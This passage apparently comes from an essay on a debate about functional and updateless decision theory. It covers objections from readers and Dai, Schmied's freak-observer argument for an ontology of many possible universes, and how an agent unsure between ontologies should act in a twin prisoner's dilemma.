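Several readers denied that any metaphysics was necessary. One compared the case with poker, where the best strategy may be to roll a die in a certain position and fold on some results, even though raising would have a better expected value at that moment. Few people think a player who folds must believe in other realities. Schmied replied that poker players usually meet again, so folding can bring ordinary benefits later. The reader then imagined a single game against an alien who will never meet another human,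 and said game theorists would give the same advice. Schmied thought that advice would be wrong. The reader's example shows that experts recommend such strategies without discussing metaphysics, but it doesn't show that the player has a good reason to fold once she has seen the die.

The philosophical alternative is to judge the rationality of algorithms and acts separately. A commenter on Schmied's Substack said that the algorithm it is rational to choose need not output the rational act, just as the best moral rules can require an act that is not the best one available. This would avoid the question of ontology. Schmied disagreed, because defenders of FDT claim that refusing is the correct act, and he thinks they are right. In his view, we can't say what is rational without metaphysics.

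Commenting on the second post, Dai pointed out that he had been open about his assumptions from the start. His first post on updateless decision theory treated the decision-maker as a program that cares about what happens in other programs or mathematical structures. In it, he cited the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that every mathematical structure physically exists. Dai thought the presentation of FDT had made this side of the subject less prominent. He also suspected that FDT had become better known than his own theory more for social reasons than for its merits.

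He then raised a problem for Schmied's programme. If all possible worlds exist, it makes some sense for an agent not to discard the worlds that her observations seem to exclude. But an agent might also refuse to update on logical facts. For instance, she could pay up when a digit of pi comes out the wrong way, because she would have gained if it had come out the other way. Justifying this in the same manner would require impossible worlds to exist, which Dai thought made no sense. The algorithmic ontology has the same problem, since a world in which Anna's program has a different output is impossible.

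### Freak observers

In his third post Schmied defends the metaphysics he had asked for. His argument is roughly this:

1. Many possible universes are consistent with everything I observe.
2. In some of them I am a "freak observer", a chance arrangement of matter that has my present experience for a moment and then falls apart. A storm could by coincidence carry out the right computation.
3. I can't give this a probability of zero, for almost any universe that has enough going on in it.
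4. If my choice can have some effect on those universes, I should take them into account when I decide.
5. So in practice I will always act as if they exist to some extent, which amounts to believing that they do.

In the blackmail case, the agent might be a freak observer in a universe where a predictor is still considering whether to threaten someone just like her. By refusing, she makes it true that he expects a refusal and leaves that other person alone. This appeals to her only if she cares about the other person, because her own experience will end in a moment if she is a freak observer. Schmied answers Dai's problem by extending the argument to logical facts. Someone who has calculated a digit of pi might be a freak observer with a false belief about the result, so she can take the other answer seriously without believing in an impossible world.

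A reader objected that a probability can be above zero and still be too small to affect any decision. Schmied leaves open how much weight each universe should get, and admits that someone who gives very little weight to the universes without blackmail will pay. The recommendation to refuse therefore depends on the weights, and he gives only a loose argument that suitable ones are plausible.

The fourth step matters more for the ontology. Schmied says that a freak observer can affect these universes if we use evidential or logical counterfactuals. Lewis could accept the first three steps, agree that he might be a storm on another world, and point out that a momentary storm has no causal effect on what a distant predictor expects. To accept the fourth step, he would have to agree that evidence about things he can't influence should count, or that his choice covers every instance of his reasoning.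 Ben already accepts the first claim and Anna the second. The argument gives them more places where their choices might matter, but it can't persuade someone who holds neither view.

### Choosing while the question is open

Kollin thinks that some ontologies are more reasonable than others, but he doesn't claim to know which of these two is better. In his view, a person who has no view about ontology can still treat FDT and updateless CDT as one decision theory, and argue about updatelessness and the two rules without settling what an agent is.

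That advice helps with theory, but the prisoner still has to choose. Suppose she follows the causal rule, faces her exact twin and is unsure which ontology is correct. If she may average over the two ontologies in the ordinary way, her calculation is the same as that of a functional agent who isn't sure that her opponent runs her program. She should then cooperate if she gives the algorithmic ontology a probability above 0.001. She might find every argument for it weak, give it a probability of 0.01, and still cooperate.
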